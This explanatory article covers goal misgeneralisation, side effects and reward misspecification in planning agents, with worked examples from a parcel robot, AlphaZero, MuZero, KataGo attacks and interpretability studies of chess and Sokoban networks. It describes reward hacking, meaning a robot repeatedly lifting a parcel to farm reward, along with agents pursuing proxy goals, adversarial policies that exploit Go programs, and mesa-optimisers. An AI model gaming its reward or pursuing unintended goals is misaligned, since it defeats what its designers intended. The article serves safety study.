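# Goal misgeneralisation and unintended side effects in AI agents that plan

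## What are planning agents, goal misgeneralisation and side effects?

A planning agent is a computer program that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. It scores the predicted outcome of each possible sequence of actions it considers and carries out the sequence that scores best. Chess programs and some robots work this way. A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. It also carries out tasks with many steps, but how far it plans in this sense is an open question.

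A planning agent can be very capable and still produce results people did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, even though its training reward was correct. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the designer or user did not want, such as damage the agent causes while completing the task. Either problem can occur without the other.

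Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. A small example is enough to explain the terms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room and finds a vase in its path. The version below replaces the box with a parcel and adds numbers.

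### A robot, a parcel and a vase

Five squares lie in a row. The robot stands on the first, a vase stands on the third, and the parcel lies on the fifth, beside the door. Each step takes the robot one square forwards, backwards or to either side. It can reach the parcel by walking straight ahead, which takes four steps and breaks the vase, or by stepping aside, walking past the vase and stepping back in, which takes six.

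The state is the situation at a given moment: here, where the robot and the parcel are, and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as a step forwards. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. The reward function is the formula that scores the agent's behaviour. In this room it gives 1 when the robot reaches the parcel and takes away 0.05 for every step. An episode is one run, from the start until the robot has the parcel or the clock stops (say after 20 steps), and the return is the total reward over the episode. For the two routes that comes to:

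- through the vase: 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80
- around the vase: 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70

To plan, the robot also needs a model, a rule that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. With four moves available at each step, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 six-step sequences, few enough for a computer to try them all in the model before the robot moves. The sequence with the highest return, 0.80, goes through the vase, so the robot takes that path.

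Every part of the agent is working correctly here. The model may well predict the broken vase perfectly, since the vase is part of the state. But no term in the reward function depends on the vase, so futures with and without a broken vase get the same score, apart from the penalty for the steps taken. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective about one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that an agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage.

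The short route's advantage can be tiny. If the penalty for each step is 0.001 instead of 0.05, the short route earns 0.996 and the long one 0.994, and the agent still breaks the vase. Removing the step penalty may not help either, because most work in reinforcement learning uses a discounted return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that each reward is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no step penalty, a parcel delivered after four steps is worth 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961 and one delivered after six is worth 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941. The routes tie only if there is no step penalty and no discounting, and then whether the vase breaks depends on how the program breaks ties.

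An obvious fix is to deduct reward for breaking the vase. Any deduction above 0.10 is enough, because the short route earns only 0.10 more than the long one. With a deduction of 0.50, the short route earns 0.30, and the planner sends the robot around the vase. But the designer has to think of the vase first, and a real room contains many other things the robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. Some later work therefore penalises change in general, using what researchers call an impact penalty.

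Not every change counts as a side effect. The robot moves the parcel because the task requires it. It may also leave faint tracks on the carpet, which the task does not require, but nobody minds them. Amodei and colleagues similarly say that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. They do expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, because the current state of things may reflect what people want. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments from 2017, puts special weight on changes that are hard or impossible to reverse. The robot can put back a chair it has shifted, but it cannot restore a broken vase.

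### The parcel moves

Suppose the designer now deducts 0.50 for a broken vase, so the reward function covers everything that matters in this room. The designer trains a policy over thousands of episodes, and in every one the parcel lies by the door. The trained robot walks around the vase, reaches the parcel in six steps and receives a reward of 0.70, the highest possible in these episodes.

Then somebody leaves the parcel under the window, three steps from where the robot starts. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The robot still walks around the vase, but it goes to the door and stays there until time runs out.

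The robot still walks as well as before and the vase is intact, but it has ignored the parcel. It has lost 0.05 on each of 20 steps, for a return of −1.00, while a robot that went to the window would have earned 0.85. A policy's regret is the gap between its return and the highest return any policy could earn in the same situation, here 0.85 − (−1.00) = 1.85.

The robot stands there while the score runs down because, in ordinary training, the reward function affects behaviour by changing the policy, and the policy stays fixed once training ends. During training, "fetch the parcel" and "go to the door" required exactly the same steps, so no episode gave a lower score to a policy that was heading for the door. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a goal such as "go to the door" a proxy goal, meaning one that calls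 for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. (Elsewhere, "proxy" often means an imperfect objective that the designers themselves wrote down, which is a different problem because here they wrote down the right one.) Why training should settle on the proxy when the intended goal would have scored just as well is a harder question, which belongs with the formal definitions of goal misgeneralisation.

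*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's goals by its behaviour. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well. The agent doesn't have to represent the goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. Similarly, the learned goal is the one that best explains what the trained agent does, including in new situations.

Such explanations are provisional, because several goals can fit the same behaviour. The robot's walk to the door fits "go to the door", "go to the far end of the row" and "go to where the parcel used to be" equally well. To tell these goals apart, somebody would have to put the robot in a room with the door in a different wall. An observer can be sure that the robot has the wrong goal while having little idea which wrong goal it has.

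Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. If somebody had put the parcel on a shelf beyond the robot's reach, the robot would have come back without it whatever its goal was, and that would be a failure of capability.

### Telling the failures apart

Trained systems ordinarily go wrong through capability failure, in which an agent loses its skills in a new situation and acts incompetently. The term goal misgeneralisation took hold in 2022, largely to distinguish failures in which the agent stays capable but pursues an unintended objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recount that Christiano had already drawn this distinction, calling the first kind of generalisation failure "benign" and the second "malign".

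Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward function itself, which gives high scores to behaviour that nobody wants. Suppose the designer of the parcel robot gives a reward of 1 for every lift of the parcel and forgets to end the episode after the first lift. Putting the parcel down and lifting it again takes two steps, incurs a total penalty of 0.10 and earns a reward of 1. Each repetition therefore adds 0.90 to the robot's total, so the highest-scoring plan is to stand by the door lifting the same parcel until time runs out.

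| Failure | What the robot does | Is the reward correct? | Does the robot keep its skills? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Fetches the parcel and breaks the vase | No, it leaves out the vase | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Walks skilfully to the door when the parcel is under the window | Yes | Yes |
| Capability failure | Bumps along the wall when the parcel is under the window, and gets nowhere | Yes | No |
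| Reward misspecification | Lifts the same parcel over and over | No, it pays for every lift | Yes |

The first and last rows have the same answers because side effects and gaming the formula both come from a faulty reward. Amodei and colleagues, who call the latter reward hacking, group both under the wrong objective function. They are still worth distinguishing. The robot that breaks the vase has done its job, but its formula leaves out the vase, whereas the robot that keeps lifting the parcel is exploiting a term that is in the formula. A designer can look for the second fault by examining the existing terms, but this won't reveal the first, because the term is missing and there may be thousands of other missing terms.

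The row for side effects also describes only one way for them to arise. "Side effect" refers to what happened to the room, and any of the problems with the agent or its reward that the other three terms describe can lead to a broken vase. A robot that has lost its bearings might stumble into the vase. A robot heading to the wrong place might also hit it, if the vase always stood on the third square in training and the policy learned to avoid that square instead of the vase. In both cases, the reward function could have penalised broken vases correctly.

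Failures can also combine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalise badly from it. An agent could have both problems if it was rewarded for every lift and the parcel was always by the door during training. Somebody who saw it standing by the door with no parcel would see only the bad generalisation.

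Recent work applies the same distinctions to much larger systems. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list misspecified goals and misgeneralised goals as two separate ways an AI system can come to act against its developers' intentions. For agents that operate a user's computer, *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses the term "unintended behavior" only for coordinated, goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome, and excludes capability failures.

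The distinction between skill and goal matters in practice, especially for an agent that plans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner with one learned part that predicts what each action will lead to and another that scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions should reduce capability failures. But if the scoring part is biased, they can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong thing. Suppose the scoring part of the robot in the parcel room has learned to give high marks to the doorway. With a poor map of the room, the robot wanders and sometimes comes across the parcel by luck, but with a good map it reaches the doorway every time.

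*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) suggests for a similar reason that goal misgeneralisation may be the more dangerous of the two. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about whatever bad states that goal favours.

Goal misgeneralisation can only happen if the agent has learned its goal. A planner that uses the designer's reward function directly, with a correct model and enough time to search, would find the three-step route to the window and take it instead of going to the door. Side effects can occur without learning, because the same planner would break any vase in its path that the designer had left out of the reward function.

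Board games come close to this cleaner case, because the rules determine who has won. But a program that cannot search to the end of the game still needs a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state and is usually learned. In the parcel room, a state one step from the parcel has a value of 0.95. A value function trained only with parcels by the door might also give 0.95 to the square next to the door, whether or not a parcel is there.

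## How does a game-playing program choose its moves?

The parcel robot could try all 4,096 of its six-step plans before it moved, but no computer can try every possible sequence of moves in a whole game of chess or Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of sequences at about bᵈ, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a typical game. For chess, b is about 35 and d about 80, so there are more than 10¹²³ sequences. For Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, which gives nearly 10³⁶⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion chess sequences every second would need more than 10¹⁰⁵ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

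A program can therefore explore only a tiny part of the tree. It can look a few moves ahead and estimate who is winning, and it can skip moves that look bad. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classic design, in which a search function looks ahead and an evaluation function gives each position a number. Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and it was still used in Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

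These programs choose moves by minimax. The program scores the positions at the end of its search and works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's, assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. People designed the formulas that produced these scores. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a leading chess program, added up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

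Researchers doubted that this approach could work in Go, where positions are much harder to evaluate. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, used neural networks to evaluate positions and suggest moves. It learned first from 30 million positions in human games and then from games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess, it lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's roughly 70 million.

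### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero has one neural network that takes a position and gives two outputs. The first is a probability for each move, which works as an initial guess at what to play. The second is a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

The program uses both outputs in a tree search. The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to another position. AlphaZero builds the tree by running simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation has four steps.

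The first step is selection. The program starts at the root and follows moves through the tree until it comes to a position it has not yet evaluated. At every position on the way, it takes the move a with the largest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where

- Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations returned after trying move a from this position, or 0 if none has tried it
- P(a) is the probability that the network gave to move a
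- n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried move a from this position
- N is the total number of such tries for all moves from this position
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has explored little.

In the second step, expansion, the program adds the new position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move. In the third step, evaluation, the network estimates the position's value. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result instead. In the last step, backup, the program retraces its path to the root. It adds one to the count of each move it took and includes the new value in that move's average. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the value changes sign with each move on the way back.

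As an example, suppose c is 1.5 and the program has run 12 simulations from a position with three legal moves.

| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

For move A, the bonus is 1.5 × 0.6 × √12 / 11 ≈ 0.28. Move B has half of A's probability, but the program has tried it only twice, so its bonus is larger and the next simulation explores B. Suppose that simulation returns −0.2. B's average drops to (0.55 + 0.55 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.30. N is now 13, and the scores are about 0.80 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.54 for C, so the program explores A next.

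The program eventually tries C, because C's score rises with √N while it remains untried. If A keeps returning 0.50 and B keeps returning 0.30, C has the highest score after 24 simulations, so the 25th explores it. The program would take far longer to try a move that the network rated as close to impossible, which matters if the network is wrong about that move.

When the simulations are over, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, because an average over a few visits is unreliable. Move B had the best average in the table, and one bad result nearly halved it. A move collects many visits only if its average stays high as the search goes deeper.

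AlphaZero also differs from minimax programs in averaging the values of the positions below a move. Silver and colleagues suggest that this suits a neural network, which can make occasional large errors, because the errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions. Minimax carries the largest errors up to the root, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. Averaging helps only if some values are too high and others too low. If the network overrates a whole family of similar positions, the average will be too high as well.

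### How the search trains the network

AlphaZero starts with random network weights and knows nothing about good play beyond the rules. It improves by playing against itself and using its own searches as lessons. For each position in a game, it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π(a), and the final result z for the player to move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

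(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value for the position and p(a) is its probability for move a. The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the visit shares. The third term, weighted by a constant λ, keeps the network's adjustable numbers θ small, which makes it less likely to memorise its training games.

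Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a search of 800 simulations visits them 560, 200 and 40 times. The visit shares are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so training raises the network's probability for A and lowers the other two. If the network valued the position at 0.5 and the player went on to lose, the first term of the loss is (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25, and training lowers that value.

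The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network improves its first guesses by learning to imitate the search, so the next search starts from better guesses. During training, the program picks some moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited them, and adds noise to the probabilities at the root so that its games vary.

Even after training, search adds a great deal to a program's strength in Go. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero's strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With search, it reached 5,185. Without search, playing the network's most probable move, it reached 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

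### How MuZero learns its own model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. A robot usually has no equivalent set of rules for its environment. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model and uses it to search ahead.

MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns the board or the recent screen images into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. The search can then run much as AlphaZero's does, using the second part instead of the rules of the game.

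To train the model, the program feeds it five consecutive actions from recorded play. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, and the predicted probabilities with the visit shares from the search. In board games, it compares the predicted values with the final result. In Atari video games, which can be very long, it compares them with the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that.

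AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to find the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three, except that it still checks at the root of the search tree that the move it is about to make is legal. Its search can continue past the end of a game, and the model is trained to keep predicting the same value there. With this model, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record for average score across 57 Atari games.

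This training only requires the hidden state to support predictions of reward, value and the choice of action. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that it need not contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, or correspond to the true state of the environment. In the parcel room, if the reward function leaves out the vase, a model trained this way might predict every reward correctly without recording whether the vase is broken.

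### Where the objective enters

AlphaZero's only objective is the result of the game. The search uses this result directly when a simulation reaches the end of a game, which the program scores under the rules. Otherwise, the search relies on value estimates learned from the results of earlier games. The move probabilities also reflect the objective, but indirectly, because the network learned them from searches that used those results and estimates.

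MuZero can also count rewards along the way. It adds up the predicted rewards for each step of a simulation, then adds the estimated value of the last state, applying a discount factor if there is one. In the parcel room without discounting, one possible path goes straight through the vase and stops one step short of the parcel. The rewards for its three steps total −0.15 and the last state has a value of 0.95, so the simulation returns 0.80. Three steps along the route around the vase also total −0.15, but the state there has a value of only 0.85, so the simulation returns 0.70. The robot got the same returns by trying every sequence to the end, and the search likewise favours the route through the vase.

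A game-playing program chooses moves by their expected result or reward, and other facts about the world affect the choice only by changing that expectation. In training, AlphaGo Zero received a score of 1 for a win, whether by half a point or by fifty. Similarly, sacrificing a queen doesn't lower a chess program's evaluation of its position if its chances of winning stay the same. Designers want this in chess because losing a queen does no lasting damage, unlike breaking a vase.

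### What planning contributes

A program that combines search with a learned network could play well because of either one. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tried to separate their contributions by removing parts of MuZero's planning. They tested each version on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board and three simulated control problems. They scored performance on a scale where 0% is the level of an untrained policy and 100% is the level of the full MuZero.

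A version that chose its actions without search and looked only one step ahead to produce its training targets scored a median of 46.7%. Using deep search only to produce the training targets raised the score to 68.5%. Using it only to choose actions during training, so that the program learned from better play, raised the score from 46.7% to 66.7%. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning helps most while the agent is learning. Deep search was often unnecessary, and looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go on a small board.

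This seems to conflict with AlphaGo Zero, which lost more than 2,000 Elo points without its search. Part of the explanation is probably the task. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept improving in full-sized Go when they gave it about 100 times as much thinking time as in training. In Atari games the improvement was small and levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. MuZero did well there even when it followed the network's first choice, and they suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. (Whether a network can go further and plan internally is a separate question.)

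He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then used the learned models to predict the rewards that various policies would earn. The predictions got worse as the policies became less like the ones that had produced the training data. A planner looking for a much better policy has to consider unfamiliar actions, for which the model is least accurate. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because the term P(a) steers it towards familiar actions, but this also restricts how much planning can improve the policy.

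Hamrick and colleagues tested whether planning helps agents in unfamiliar mazes. They found that it could make up for a small distribution shift if the model was good enough, but did not produce strong generalisation by itself. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) got a more favourable result on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. MuZero did better than a similar agent without a model on levels that neither had seen. Training the model to predict more about its observations, such as the images themselves, helped further.

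In Procgen, though, the new levels keep the old goal. Anand and colleagues also tested the same methods on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, where an agent can face reward functions it never had in training. The methods helped less there. A good model can help an agent get through a new maze without helping it identify a new goal.

### Errors in rarely visited positions

A program that learns from its own games trains mostly on the positions that arise in them. The longer of AlphaGo Zero's two training runs consisted of 29 million games of at most 722 moves each, or at most about 21 billion positions. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and for nearly all of them the program depends on the network's ability to generalise.

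In noughts and crosses, a computer can work out the true value of every position, so researchers can check a program's value estimates. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on the game. The program learned to play optimally, but its value estimates were still wrong in many positions, and the largest errors were in positions it had rarely or never visited during training. In some cases the network confidently predicted a loss for a player who could win. Sometimes its move probabilities still favoured the winning move in such a position, because the training formula rewards the accuracy of the value estimates and the move probabilities separately and doesn't require them to agree.

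Grupen and colleagues say that search hides these errors. A wrong estimate does no harm if the search continues past it to the end of the game, or if good play never reaches the position. Someone who judged the program only by its results would see no sign of a problem.

An opponent's mistake can take the program into such a position. In *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, Unverzagt (2023) trained a version of MuZero on the same game and counted its bad decisions across all possible positions. After ordinary training, it made about 340. Unverzagt then made the agent play more randomly for the first part of each training game and then return to its best play, so that it could learn how to respond after mistakes. The average number of bad decisions fell to 0.8. However, noughts and crosses is small enough for random play to cover, and Unverzagt does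 not claim that the method would solve the problem in Go.

In Go, people have deliberately found and used such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses an AlphaZero-style network and search. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could make only legal moves, but during training and its searches it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

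The game ends when both players pass. In the first attack, the opponent got KataGo to pass too early, while the opponent was still ahead under the computer rules. The opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and trained a new opponent against the patched version.

The new opponent found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring before KataGo protected it. The opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It still won 95.7% of games when the patched KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched KataGo running 10 million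 simulations per move, the opponent won 72% of games.

The opponent lost even to amateurs, but its strategy also worked against other leading Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. The weakness was therefore not limited to one network. A great deal of extra search reduced it but did not remove it. The selection rule partly explains this, because a simulation reveals the danger only if it follows the right moves far enough, and the network's probabilities and values both influence which moves the search follows.

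KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports further attacks on the retrained versions. A new opponent won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations per move. After more retraining, another opponent won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations per move. The extra training had made the attack harder, but it still worked with larger, oblong rings.

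These are capability failures. KataGo's network learned to predict who would win, and it predicts badly around these rings. KataGo loses its own stones there in positions that people find easy to play correctly, and nothing in the games suggests that it was skilfully pursuing some other result. The passing trick is a little less clear, because human players would often treat the opponent's scattered stones as already lost, so KataGo's early pass also fits a goal such as "win by the usual human count". But that attack worked only against KataGo with little or no search. A search that looks as far as the second pass gets the score under the computer rules, which suggests a bad prediction by the network more than a different goal.

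## Do trained networks plan internally, and do they have goals?

Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether AlphaGo optimises outcomes, meaning that it chooses each move because of where it leads. AlphaGo compares outcomes when it searches, but it also relies on a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability.

One side points out that this network only suggests moves in response to the position on the board, and has no step for comparing the results of two moves. AlphaGo was also much weaker when its developers removed the network, so comparing outcomes did not account for all of its strength. On this view, the value estimates don't settle the matter either, because they come from earlier games and might track something that went along with winning in those games, such as capturing pieces.

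The other side replies that the network is a cache, a store of earlier answers that saves a program from working them out again. AlphaZero's network learned to imitate its own searches, so its suggestions summarise what those searches found. A cache speeds up a calculation without changing what the program calculates. Suppose the network gives a value of 0.6 to positions in which the program has just captured a queen, but in one of them the opponent can force checkmate. A search that reaches the checkmate scores it −1 under the rules, which lowers the average value of the capture. The network's errors matter less as the search gets longer. Programs of this kind also give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, which fits an objective of winning better than one of capturing.

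The reply fits AlphaZero better than the original AlphaGo, whose policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts. It also describes search in the limit, and real searches stop well short of that. KataGo kept losing its ringed groups even with very long searches, but bad predictions caused those losses, so they are poor evidence of a different objective.

The argument depends on the search using the real rules. MuZero searches with a learned model, so more search brings it closer to the best move according to that model, even if the model predicts some rewards wrongly.

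Neither side's argument explains how AlphaGo Zero's network plays so well without search. Either it has learned a huge number of good rules of thumb, or it looks ahead to some extent internally.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without search, which still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Each of the network's 15 layers has a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information stored about a particular square.

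Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes little sense to a player who hasn't foreseen the rook move, which the study calls the third move, counting both players' moves.

The first technique is probing, in which researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict some fact from a network's activations. Here, the probe predicted the square where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself. However, a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

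Activation patching tests whether it does. The researchers run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the winning move no longer works. They then run the puzzle again, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the network now gives the winning move a lower probability, the original activations for that square carried information the network needed.

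Jenner and colleagues found that patching the landing square of the third move in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square itself, was on average equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting just one of its 4,096 connections to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 at once had a much smaller effect.

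These results are good evidence that Leela uses information about a future move to choose the present one. But they cover only hard puzzles that Leela solves, and they follow only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined that question using 609 puzzles with two first moves that Leela rated about equally. Patching the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh.

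The component that Jenner and colleagues had found matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. It also matters more when checkmate is near, but it does little in some other kinds of puzzle. Cruz concedes that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Even when Leela's look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer into Leela's output stage to see what the network would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some layer but not at the last. Probing and patching gave much the same results on these puzzles as on the ones Leela solved, so the look-ahead was still working.

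Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play in the late layers. They shifted the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The same change made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

They also ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training targets. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, so training would have rewarded the sacrifice if these positions had come up. This supports the view of the network as a cache, though here the cached answer is wrong and search has to correct it.

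### Plans in a Sokoban network

The evidence for internal planning is stronger in Sokoban, where a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Several studies examine a network called DRC, which learned the game from rewards without being given a search procedure or a model of the game. DRC is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next, so it can keep working on a problem over several steps.

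In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) held the agent still at the start of a level and showed it the same picture several times. Six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the agent without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The agent sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Giving it six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circling. The researchers also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still, and these stood still more and circled less. The circling therefore seems to give the agent more time to compute. But more time could help many kinds of computation, so this result alone doesn't establish that the agent is planning.

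In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded plans from the network's activations. They trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes get more accurate with extra computation, and sometimes the agent appears to drop a blocked route for a longer one that works.

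Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activations to represent a plan to take the long route. When they edited the third layer, the agent pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random edits of similar size. In a similar test on the agent's own walking route, the edits worked in 98.8% of cases, but random edits also worked in 27.8%, with wide variation.

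These were simple levels that the researchers had designed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested their edits on difficult standard levels and redirected a box in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three alternative directions. The network often did not follow an edit that would have got a box stuck. Their probe could also predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

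Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the circuit that builds these plans. The network keeps a set of grids, each the same shape as the board, which they call path channels. A high number at some square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Planning then goes roughly as follows:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
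2. Small patterns of weights extend each route a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by wiping the information that channels carried over from earlier steps. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference. Using their understanding of the circuit, they also extended the network's abilities. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, but multiplying by 1.4 the weights that extend routes enabled it to solve a 40×40 level.

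The account is still partial, since 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately, but all had the same design and played the same game. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in one other type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

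### Mesa-optimisation

A network that plans in this way may be a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that searches for actions serving an internal objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019. Training searches for network weights that earn a high reward. A mesa-optimiser then runs a second search, over actions, and the objective of this second search may not match the reward.

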